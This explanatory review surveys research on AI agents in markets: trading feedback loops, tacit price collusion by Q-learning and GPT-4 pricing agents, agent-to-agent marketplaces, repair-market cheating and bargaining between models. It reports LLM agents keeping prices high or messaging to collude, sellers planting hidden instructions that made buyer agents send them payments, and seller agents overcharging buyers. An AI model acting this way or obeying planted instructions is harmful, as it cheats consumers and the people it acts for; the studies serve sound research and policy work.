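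The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and the limit applied on only 0.7% of days. With different settings, a given rise in volatility triggers only some agents, while slower sales give buyers time to arrive. The best remedy depends on the rule. Different settings cut the tail loss by 65% when every agent used a volatility rule, but by only 8% when every agent used a loss rule, and that smaller reduction could be due to chance. Slower sales worked better for loss rules, cutting the tail loss by 34%.

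The combined remedy reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including different forms of price impact. All 14 kept two important features: a large share of agents followed risk rules based on the same market data, and nobody deliberately traded against the agents, because other investors appear only in the formula for price impact. Those investors' behavior could change the result completely. In a test where they withdrew more sharply during turmoil, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

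### When agents learn to follow the trend

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, argues mathematically that profit-seeking traders may sell alongside Kohli's agents rather than buy what those agents sell too cheaply. Her market is an *automated market maker*, a pool of two assets that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. If a pool holds 100 coins and $10,000, a coin costs $100. The formula keeps the product of the number of coins and the number of dollars constant, so a trader who puts in $1,000 receives about nine coins and raises the price to $121. The same trade would move the price less in a larger pool, so the pool's size determines market depth.

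In Aldridge's basic model, each price change has two parts:

Price change = β × direction of the last change + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. β is positive if trend followers dominate, so falls tend to continue, and negative if traders who bet against the last move dominate, so falls tend to reverse. Markets with β at 0.8 and −0.8 have exactly the same volatility and number of bad periods. But when the magnitude of β equals that of the typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average if trend followers dominate and 1.2 if their opponents do.

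A regulator who watched only volatility would therefore miss the difference. Volatility would also reveal little in Kohli's simulation, where it rises only from 19.5% to 19.7% a year when agents hold 15% of the market. Aldridge proposes counting how often a price change has the same direction as the one before. If β is as large as typical news, 27 observations are enough to identify its sign with at most a 5% chance of error, but about 2,700 are needed for the same guarantee if β is a tenth as large.

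Aldridge then adds agents that learn which behaviour is profitable. They can follow the trend for one period, bet against it or stay out. Betting against it always loses money in this model, because the trend followers' orders are predictable and agents can profit from them only by trading in the same direction. Following the trend is also more profitable when more agents do it, which is the same strategic complementarity that drives a run on a fund.

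The outcome therefore depends on how many agents follow the trend at the start. In one simulation, when 15% of the learning agents began as trend followers, their share fell to about 1%. When 40% did, their share rose to 98%, and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.62 to 3.59 periods.

Market makers who earn a fee for taking the other side of trades can shorten the runs, but they may leave abruptly. In Aldridge's example, they all leave once the money following trends passes 0.51, on a scale where 1 is the maximum in the earlier simulation, and return only after it falls below 0.21. She recommends charging traders who take liquidity and paying those who provide it, because a single fee for everyone can discourage trend followers but cannot make betting against them profitable.

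The claim that nobody profits by opposing a fall depends on the strong assumption that the learning agents have no outside price or estimate of true value to compare with the pool's price. Aldridge acknowledges that traders who buy when the pool is cheaper than another exchange could stop a fall, and such traders are common in real cryptocurrency markets. Her simulations confirm that she solved the model correctly, but they don't show whether real agents behave like the ones in it.

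### Evidence from real markets

The companion study *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) offers little evidence of feedback in practice. It trained three kinds of learning agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. One kind sought steady returns, another earned a bonus for frequent trading, and the third earned a bonus for following trends. Each agent traded alone and could not move the price, so the experiment could not produce a feedback loop.

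In the price data, hours with falls of more than 2% clustered together slightly more than expected by chance, but a fall in one hour did not reliably predict a fall in the next. Aldridge and colleagues attribute the clustering to turbulent periods, when large moves in both directions are common. These results don't rule out feedback that lasts only minutes or appears only in a crisis.

Neither Kohli nor Aldridge cites a market fall in 2026 in which AI agents are known to have played a part, and Kohli notes that data on agents' orders do not yet exist at scale. The loop did appear that year among human-run funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how hedge funds amplified moves in British government bond yields by reducing their borrowing after war began in the Middle East in late February. The market absorbed the sales, partly because pension-related funds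 had become more resilient since a crisis in 2022.

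## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Agents' reactions to one another drove share prices down in the last section, but among sellers they can keep prices up. A seller may decide not to cut its price if it expects its rivals to cut theirs in response. *Tacit collusion* means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between sellers. Economists studied it long before AI, mostly in markets with few sellers, such as two petrol stations at the same crossroads.

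Software now sets many prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that by 2015 over a third of vendors in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing.

### When a price cut does not pay

Suppose two shops sell similar coats and set their prices every day. If both charge a high price, each earns $50 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 that day. If both charge a low price, each earns $20. Each shop charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price forever.

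Whether a cut pays depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. It is below 1 because money received now can earn interest and because the market may not last. The two options are worth:

Keep the high price: 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

Undercut: 80 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 80 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if:

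δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit) = (80 − 50) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

| Discount factor | Keep the high price | Undercut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $71 | $89 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.9 | $500 | $260 |

Shops that change prices daily have a discount factor very close to 1 because a day's interest is tiny, so impatience rarely stops pricing software from colluding. The number of sellers matters more. If n sellers of identical goods share a profit equally, one of them can take the whole profit by cutting its price slightly. If the competition that follows leaves them all with nothing, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Rivals must also notice a cut soon enough to respond.

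Under this condition, high prices can last, but competing every day is also an equilibrium, and so are many outcomes in between. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain but doesn't predict which one a particular pair of algorithms will reach. Researchers have therefore turned to simulation.

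### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning agents set prices in a market with two similar products. If each unit costs $1 to make, the first seller's demand is:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The cheaper product sells more but doesn't take the whole market. The 1 stands for customers who buy neither. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.93. High prices can last in this market if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, and the agents used 0.95.

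Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates of what a price is worth in a situation. After each period, the agent updated one of them:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main case. The last term allows an agent to learn that a profitable price cut now leads to a price war later. The agents had no instructions to collude and could not send messages. They began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time, about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

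The researchers measured the outcome with a *profit gain*:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For the coat shops, a daily profit of $44 each would be a gain of 24/30, or 80%. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. In the main case, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. In many experiments with people, tacit collusion is rare with three sellers and almost absent with four.

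To find out why the agents didn't undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to do so for a single period after learning had finished. The other agent lowered its price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When both agents had been charging $1.78, the one that had not cut dropped to about $1.54, whether its rival's cut had been large or small. After a small forced cut, both agents then charged less than the cut price. This is consistent with punishment, but not with a system that simply drifts back to its old prices.

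### Threats or mistakes

Badly trained sellers may charge too much by accident, so high prices alone do not prove collusion. In a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning firms restricted their output, which raises prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and maximized only immediate profit. Such firms cannot use threats, so their high prices seem to result from a failure to learn.

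Calvano and colleagues found that the high prices depended on the agents' ability to punish price cuts, and that the agents had learned well. When the discount factor was lowered to 0.35, where threats should no longer work, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for as much as 12 points of that. Agents without memory, which cannot punish past price cuts, also gained little. In the main case, the two agents' strategies were in equilibrium in about half of the simulated markets, and on average an agent earned only 0.2% less than it would have with its best possible strategy.

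This is good evidence of real tacit collusion, but in a market unusually favourable to it. With settings in the middle of the tested range, learning took 850,000 periods on average. Two shops that changed their prices every minute would need about 19 months, during which they would set many prices at random and demand would have to stay constant. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier. But when they let a seller enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable.

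Other learning rules often end up near the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues tested seven in pairs, in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairs that did not include a rule called UCB had competitive prices. One of the seven, PPO, optimizes for long-run profit, as Q-learning does, so that goal alone does not lead to high prices. Q-learning itself was not tested, and identical products make undercutting more profitable, so this is not a failed replication of the Q-learning result.

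Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits and keeps no record of its rival's prices, so punishment is an unlikely explanation. Both sides of the dispute therefore seem to be right about some algorithms. Customers pay the high price either way, but whether it comes from punishment or from a mistake affects how long it will last. A firm can profit by replacing an algorithm that overcharges by mistake, but it would gain very little by replacing a well-trained Q-learning agent.

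### Language models as sellers

LLM agents do not need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods at a time in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received its costs, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous period. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer.

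All agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with one of two endings. The profit ending included a warning against actions "which undermine profitability". The exploration ending encouraged exploration and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each ending, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit ending led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked GPT-4 agents given the profit ending, they correctly answered that lower prices sell more, so the exploration ending didn't lead to lower prices by giving agents information they lacked.

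The agents may keep prices high to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their written plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Stated reasons can be misleading, so the researchers tested whether they affected prices. They returned to an early period of each run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are 0.45 apart. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but this happened in both tests, so it cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

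The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. When a rival lowered its price by ten cents, an agent with the profit ending lowered its own by about one cent in the next period, and part of that reduction carried over into later periods. With the other ending, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But if agents responded to large cuts in the same proportion, a seller that undercut the monopoly price for one period would lose only about a third of its extra profit to the rival's reaction, so the cut would still be profitable. The prospect of a price war may have done more to keep prices high than the retaliation a price cut would have provoked.

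The high prices persisted when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other and when the two sellers had different instructions. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices were again above the competitive level.

LLM agents can also avoid competition by dividing up markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had agents choose how much of several goods to sell, and they tended to specialise in different ones. Two coat makers would similarly avoid competing if one sold only in the north and the other only in the south.

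### The same kind of model at high and low prices

In the most informative recent study, published in October 2026, Bichler and colleagues reproduced the high prices set by LLMs with one set-up and got nearly competitive prices with another, using the same broad class of models in both.

In the set-up based on Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agent sees the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets one price every period. In the alternative set-up, the agent reads a summary of how its own prices have performed and assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices. A program then uses these probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 periods, which saves money because the model runs less often. The table shows the results for identical products.

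| LLM seller | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Another full-history agent | Prices stay high |
| Summary | Another summary agent | Prices fall close to the competitive level |
| Full history | A rule that raises its price after a sale and lowers it otherwise | Both reach the maximum price by period 21 |
| Full history | An algorithm that works out what every possible price would have earned | The rival undercuts it and takes 71% of profits, and prices later collapse |
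| Summary | Four algorithms that learn gradually | The LLM agent undercuts them and takes 71–72% of profits |

The third row reports a single run, and the last row reports ten runs against each rival. The last row shows why firms might adopt LLM agents even where the agents lower prices.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Letting the agent choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices the most. Agents with the full history and visible rival prices discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% for agents with neither, and an agent that doesn't consider its rival has no reason to fear a price war. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the direction of these effects is more reliable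 than their size.

Mixed pairs did not always settle on a price. A full-history agent sometimes raised its price to the maximum, which led a rival that could not see prices to charge more too. The full-history agent then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Both prices stayed above cost on average. Two agents from different suppliers can therefore keep prices high together, though these markets and the main experiment of Fish and colleagues had no more than two sellers.

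Agents that can talk to each other may form a cartel. Fish and colleagues report that in 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, published an experiment in which LLM agents used messages to collude. This is ordinary price-fixing, which would be illegal if people did it. An agent that runs a whole business usually has email, so experiments that allow communication only through prices may understate the problem.

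### Trading algorithms that hold back

Traders with private information face a problem similar to the sellers'. If several of them know that a share trading at $100 is worth $120, they earn most as a group by buying slowly, because heavy buying quickly pushes the price up to $120. But each is tempted to buy more than the others.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading algorithms that use Q-learning and found that they learned to hold back in two ways. In one, the algorithms trade cautiously until the price shows that one of them has bought too much, and then all of them punish it by trading aggressively for a while. This works only if others do little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't distinguish a rival's purchases from random ones.

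The other route, which the three economists call "artificial stupidity", works even when random trading is heavy. After unlucky losses, the algorithms stop making aggressive purchases that would be profitable on average. All of them can end up holding back this way without any threat. Anand and colleagues liken this to the hot stove effect that made Q-learning investors leave a sound fund. By either route, prices reveal less of what the traders know and so are less useful to everyone else.

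More recent work concerns algorithms that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes Wharton research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise. Economists have known since 1990 that such investors can be exploited. Speculators buy first, the rise attracts the trend followers, and the speculators sell to them at a price above the share's true value. The speculators have to resist selling early, because the first to sell gets the best price. This strategy would make prices move too much, unlike the behavior of traders who hold back, which makes prices move too little. It could also add to the feedback loops described in the last section.

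### German petrol stations and Amazon sellers

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly, for example those that began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

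Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For instance, a station might buy it because a new motorway exit has brought more customers. The researchers therefore used brand-wide adoption, which headquarters influences and which has little to do with local conditions at any one station.

Where two stations competed and both adopted the software, margins rose by about 28%, according to the version of the study circulated in 2020, and the increase began only about a year after adoption. Margins did not rise if only one of the two adopted it, or at stations without a nearby competitor. The version published in 2024 found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted the software.

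Better demand forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station without competitors. The delay is consistent with algorithms that gradually learn to avoid price wars. But the study infers adoption from prices and does not observe the algorithms, and two stations may have bought software from the same vendor. The study also predates LLM agents.

Some Amazon sellers use a more deliberate method. Leon Musolff found that their software undercuts rivals by day and resets the price to a high level at night, which can lead rivals' software to raise its prices too. Bichler and colleagues' full-history agents raised their prices in a similar way without being programmed to. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that firms' markups grew faster after the firms adopted AI pricing. That may reflect better-tailored prices as well as weaker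 competition.

### One vendor for many competitors

Competing sellers can keep prices high without learning to collude if the same company sets their prices. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the company as the hub and the sellers as the spokes.

The market used by Calvano and colleagues shows what a vendor can gain for its clients. If one seller alone raises its price from the competitive level of $1.47 to $1.60, it loses about 26% of its sales and its profit falls by 6%. If both sellers do so, each loses only about 4% of its sales and its profit rises by 22%.

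A vendor could produce this outcome without intending to. If it moves its clients' prices up and down together, customers will seem from its data to hardly react to price, and it will recommend a higher price to each client. Calvano and colleagues cite a related result that programs that ignore competitors underestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

The leading American cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competing landlords' current private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. In a separate case brought by renters, more than two dozen landlords and managers agreed in 2025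 to pay over $140 million.

Using the same pricing vendor as a competitor is not illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not allege that the software passed confidential data between hotels. Fish and colleagues quote advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn, which warns clients against adopting a pricing tool on the understanding that competitors will use it too.

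Two state laws now go further. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners. RealPage has challenged that law on free-speech grounds. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in every industry if two or more firms use them and they draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and they may not pressure others into adopting the prices it recommends.

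### High prices without anyone to blame

Neither law clearly covers two sellers that each run their own agent and watch each other's public prices. Competition law usually requires an agreement, and these sellers have none. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warned that this could open a "backdoor" to lawful collusion and called for a change in policy. A column in Mint raises the opposite concern, that existing legal doctrine can apply to such agents but may apply too broadly. Both concerns are reasonable. A law against high prices alone would also apply to a shop whose agent had only noticed that nobody nearby was cheaper, but requiring intent would exclude the pricing in nearly every experiment in this section.

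Officials have begun to ask firms to understand their own software. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". What a careful merchant should do is less clear. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiments without being instructed to.

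Testing the agent alone would not help much either. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best as a monopolist, but that test included no rival, so it could not show what two such agents would do. A test against a fixed list of rival prices would also miss how rivals react, as the pre-written market situations did in the earlier trading example. The German stations' pricing software looked harmless when only one station of a pair used it.

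An auditor could instead copy the method of Calvano and colleagues by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds. This test requires access to the rival's agent, and the result holds only for that pair. Bichler and colleagues needed 28 pairings to compare seven simple algorithms. They conclude that auditors who examine a pricing agent's model and prompt must also examine how the firm has deployed it, because even showing the agent its rival's past prices can move the market from competitive prices to high ones.

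## Markets where buyers and sellers both send agents

The pricing agents in the last section sold to customers represented only by a demand formula. Real customers may increasingly send their own agents. A shopper's agent could ask a hundred shops about sizes, parking or delivery in the time a person takes to phone one, and the shops' agents could answer at once. This should help buyers, because much of what they want to know is not on any website. But in some experiments with agents on both sides, the market favoured quick sellers over good ones, or nearly every seller cheated.

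### From search to payment

| Stage | A person buys | An agent buys from another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | She reads the first few results | It can read hundreds of results, but may choose worse from a long list |
| Enquiry | She contacts one or two sellers | It can question every seller at almost no cost, which may swamp them |
| Offer | She usually sees a posted price | It receives tailored offers within seconds, and their order of arrival may decide the sale |
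| Payment | She can change her mind at the till | It may pay for the first acceptable offer, unless its principal has to approve |

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated all four stages. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave each of 100 customers and 300 businesses an LLM agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Search results contained only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent had to ask the businesses for other details.

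The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22, so paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $22 − $10 = $12. If the customer also requires live music, paying $8 at a restaurant without it gives −$8, because fit is 0.

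When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum total utility. With an ordinary word-matching search, the commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu but ignored amenities. The enquiries were therefore useful, but the scoring exaggerates their value because few real diners would consider a good meal worthless if it lacked an amenity such as live music.

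The models came out between May 2024 and September 2025, so they are well behind those of late 2026. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. The effects may be much larger or smaller with current models.

### Longer lists and worse choices

Customers in this market did worse with longer lists of search results, even though extra results should never hurt a buyer who can ignore them. When the list grew from three restaurants to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

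Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill an agent's working memory and make early offers more likely to be poor, though they did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a marketplace could help by showing fewer results, but that would give more power to whoever chooses the results.

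Some sellers in the simulation also tried to mislead buyers' agents by putting false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business.

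Better models protect their own users but may not remove sellers' incentive to cheat. If a fifth of shoppers use agents that are vulnerable to hidden instructions, a shop that puts one in its product description could win up to a fifth of the market at almost no cost.

### When the first offer wins

The order of search results hardly affected the stronger models' choices, but the order in which offers arrived had a very large effect. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of arriving first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

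This does not quite prove that agents value speed over quality. The businesses in the search-order test were identical, and if those in the offer test were too, a customer lost nothing by accepting the first offer. The test would then show that agents don't wait for other offers, but not how much they lose by not waiting. The poor purchases from long lists suggest the loss can be large.

When buyers' agents favor the first offer they receive, this can change what sellers choose to provide. Suppose two shops offer coats at $120 each to the agents of 100 shoppers, and each agent is ten times as likely to accept the first offer as the second. Each shop can afford either a faster sales agent or a warmer lining, which would raise the coat's value to a shopper from $130 to $150.

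| What the shops pay for | Coats sold by each shop | Shoppers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the lining | 50 and 50 | $3,000 |
| One chooses speed, the other the lining | 91 and 9 | $1,180 |
| Both choose speed | 50 and 50 | $1,000 |

In the first row, either shop can raise its sales from 50 to 91 by switching to speed. The other then switches too, because this raises its sales from 9 back to 50. Both end up with the same sales as at the start, but shoppers lose $2,000. If the agents compared offers before accepting one, the warmer coat would win every sale and both shops would choose the lining.

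The shoppers' agents follow the same rule in all three rows. A developer who tested an agent in the first row, where the coats are equally good, would find nothing wrong with it. Slow shops with better coats would lose sales and might close, so average quality could fall even if no shop changed its coats or its software.

Bansal and colleagues predict that businesses will compete to reply fastest, but they did not observe this because the businesses in their simulation could not learn or invest. A marketplace could prevent such a race by collecting offers for a minute and then showing them together in random order, so that a business that replied in one second would have no advantage over one that took 50 seconds.

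### When only the seller knows what the buyer needs

A driver whose car breaks down may not know whether it needs a new engine or a new fuse, or be able to tell afterwards whether the garage did the right repair. Economists call such services *credence goods*. An agent buying a credence good can be cheated even if it compares offers carefully.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to simulate this problem in markets with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and solving it was worth $10. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive repair cost $6 and fixed both kinds. Buyers saw the sellers' prices for both repairs, and a buyer who stayed away received $1.60.

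The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, a seller could do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.
- With *verifiability*, the buyer could see which repair the seller did, so the seller had to charge the price of that repair.
- With *liability*, the seller had to fix the problem but could still overcharge.

Theory predicts that verifiability will make sellers honest. Suppose a seller charges $3 for a repair that costs it $2 and $7 for one that costs it $6. It earns $1 either way, so it gains nothing by doing the wrong repair. Buyers who understand this will look for sellers with equal profit margins on both repairs, and competition will then force every seller to offer them.

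The LLM buyers did not reason this way in single-round markets. Under verifiability, sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff charged $5 and $9 on average, a margin of $3 on either repair. A buyer could therefore expect honest treatment and an average gain of $3, but no buyer accepted. Sellers with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, which made the cheap repair more profitable. Every buyer accepted their offers, although a buyer could expect to gain only $1, less than by staying away.

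One-round markets with no rules collapsed unless sellers had instructions to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller, while everyone traded in those with liability. Erlei and Meub then ran the markets without liability for 16 rounds. Prices fell in the early rounds and most buyers began to trade, but the sellers did not become honest. The table compares a 2011 experiment on people by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter with the agent markets that had no rules and in which buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Efficiency is again the share of possible gains achieved.

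| Participants and sellers' objective | Buyers who trade | Big problems given the cheap repair | Efficiency | Seller's income per round | Buyer's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 13% | $2.36 | $1.21 |
| LLM agents, none stated | 77% | Almost 100% | 47% | $2.04 | $1.61 |
| LLM agents, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 50% | $1.31 | $2.50 |
| LLM agents, fairness | 100% | 2% | 89% | −$0.01 | $5.55 |
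| LLM agents, joint payoff | 100% | 6% | 87% | −$0.82 | $6.23 |

A one-sentence objective almost eliminated the cheating. It also moved nearly all the gains to buyers, because these sellers charged too little to cover the cost of honest repairs. A firm would not keep an agent that loses it money. Verifiability might solve this problem, since with it sellers told to be fair earned $0.85 a round, compared with $0.54 for sellers told to maximise their own payoff. But all four sellers in a market had the same objective, so the experiment does not show whether one fair seller could survive among three selfish ones.

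The efficiency figures are less reliable than the findings on behaviour. Human sellers received $1.60 when they sold nothing, which left less to gain from trade than in the LLM markets. The incomes in the third row also look too high. Sellers that never fix a big problem create only $3 per trade on average (half of $10, minus the $2 repair), but buyer and seller together made $3.81 a round. Small problems were probably more common in those markets than the design intended.

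Rules that help people did not reliably help the agents. Verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among people but cut it from 47% to 9% among LLM agents with no stated objective. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds helped in some conditions and hurt in others. The LLM buyers also tended to choose the same seller. In most of these markets, a seller with any customers had about three or four of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 among people. This is unsurprising, since every buyer runs the same model and looks mainly at the price.

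### Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. An agent interviewed each employee, and the agents then advertised, haggled and agreed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that went to a man who already owned the same model.

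Every agent in that market used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three markets whose deals nobody carried out, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

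These gains come largely at the other side's expense. A single buyer who switches from Haiku to Opus saves about $2.45 per purchase. If all buyers and sellers switch, their gains nearly cancel, and the average price rises by about 23 cents.

Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as equally fair, and Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may not notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is thin, because only 28 people had each model once in the mixed markets, too few to rule out a real preference. Of these, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. They were also judging deals that had cost them nothing.

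A stronger model does not always get the better deal when it negotiates with a model from another company. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect.

More capable models created more total value and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest group agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. How buyers and sellers split the value depended more on which company made the models than on how capable they were. When a company's models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received on average 70% of the value with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Qwen's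 strongest model kept 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to do better, as it did at Anthropic. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested older models, also found that larger models bargained better as both buyers and sellers, and that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

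Instructions seem to have mattered more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Anthropic's. In Anthropic's, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. In Liang and Xu's, the patience written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how they split the value. The instructions also differed in kind. Aggression is mainly a style of bargaining, whereas the patience setting stated how much value would be lost with each round of delay, and both sides knew it. This gave an agent that would lose little by waiting good reason to refuse a poor offer.

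Nearly all the negotiations ended in agreement, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. Liang and Xu calculate that the delay would destroy 21% to 34% of the possible value under assumed costs that they treat as a stress test. Software can exchange three offers in seconds, so the real loss may be small unless prices or stocks are changing quickly.

### Agents that hire other agents

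In the markets described so far, each agent either bought or sold. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents did both, hiring one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The agents ran on five models, most of them small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and each agent had one of five skills. An agent with a task received sealed bids, chose a contractor, inspected the finished work and decided how much to pay. The contractor was guaranteed half its bid. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest.

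When agents could trade, they produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as when they did their own tasks. This figure covers only completed tasks, so it could overstate the benefit if contractors avoided the tasks most likely to fail. Wealth was also more evenly spread with trade.

The agents had trouble judging what they bought, like the buyers of repairs. When the work was adequate, they still paid less than 95% of the agreed price 14% of the time. When quality was low but above zero, payment was only weakly related to it.

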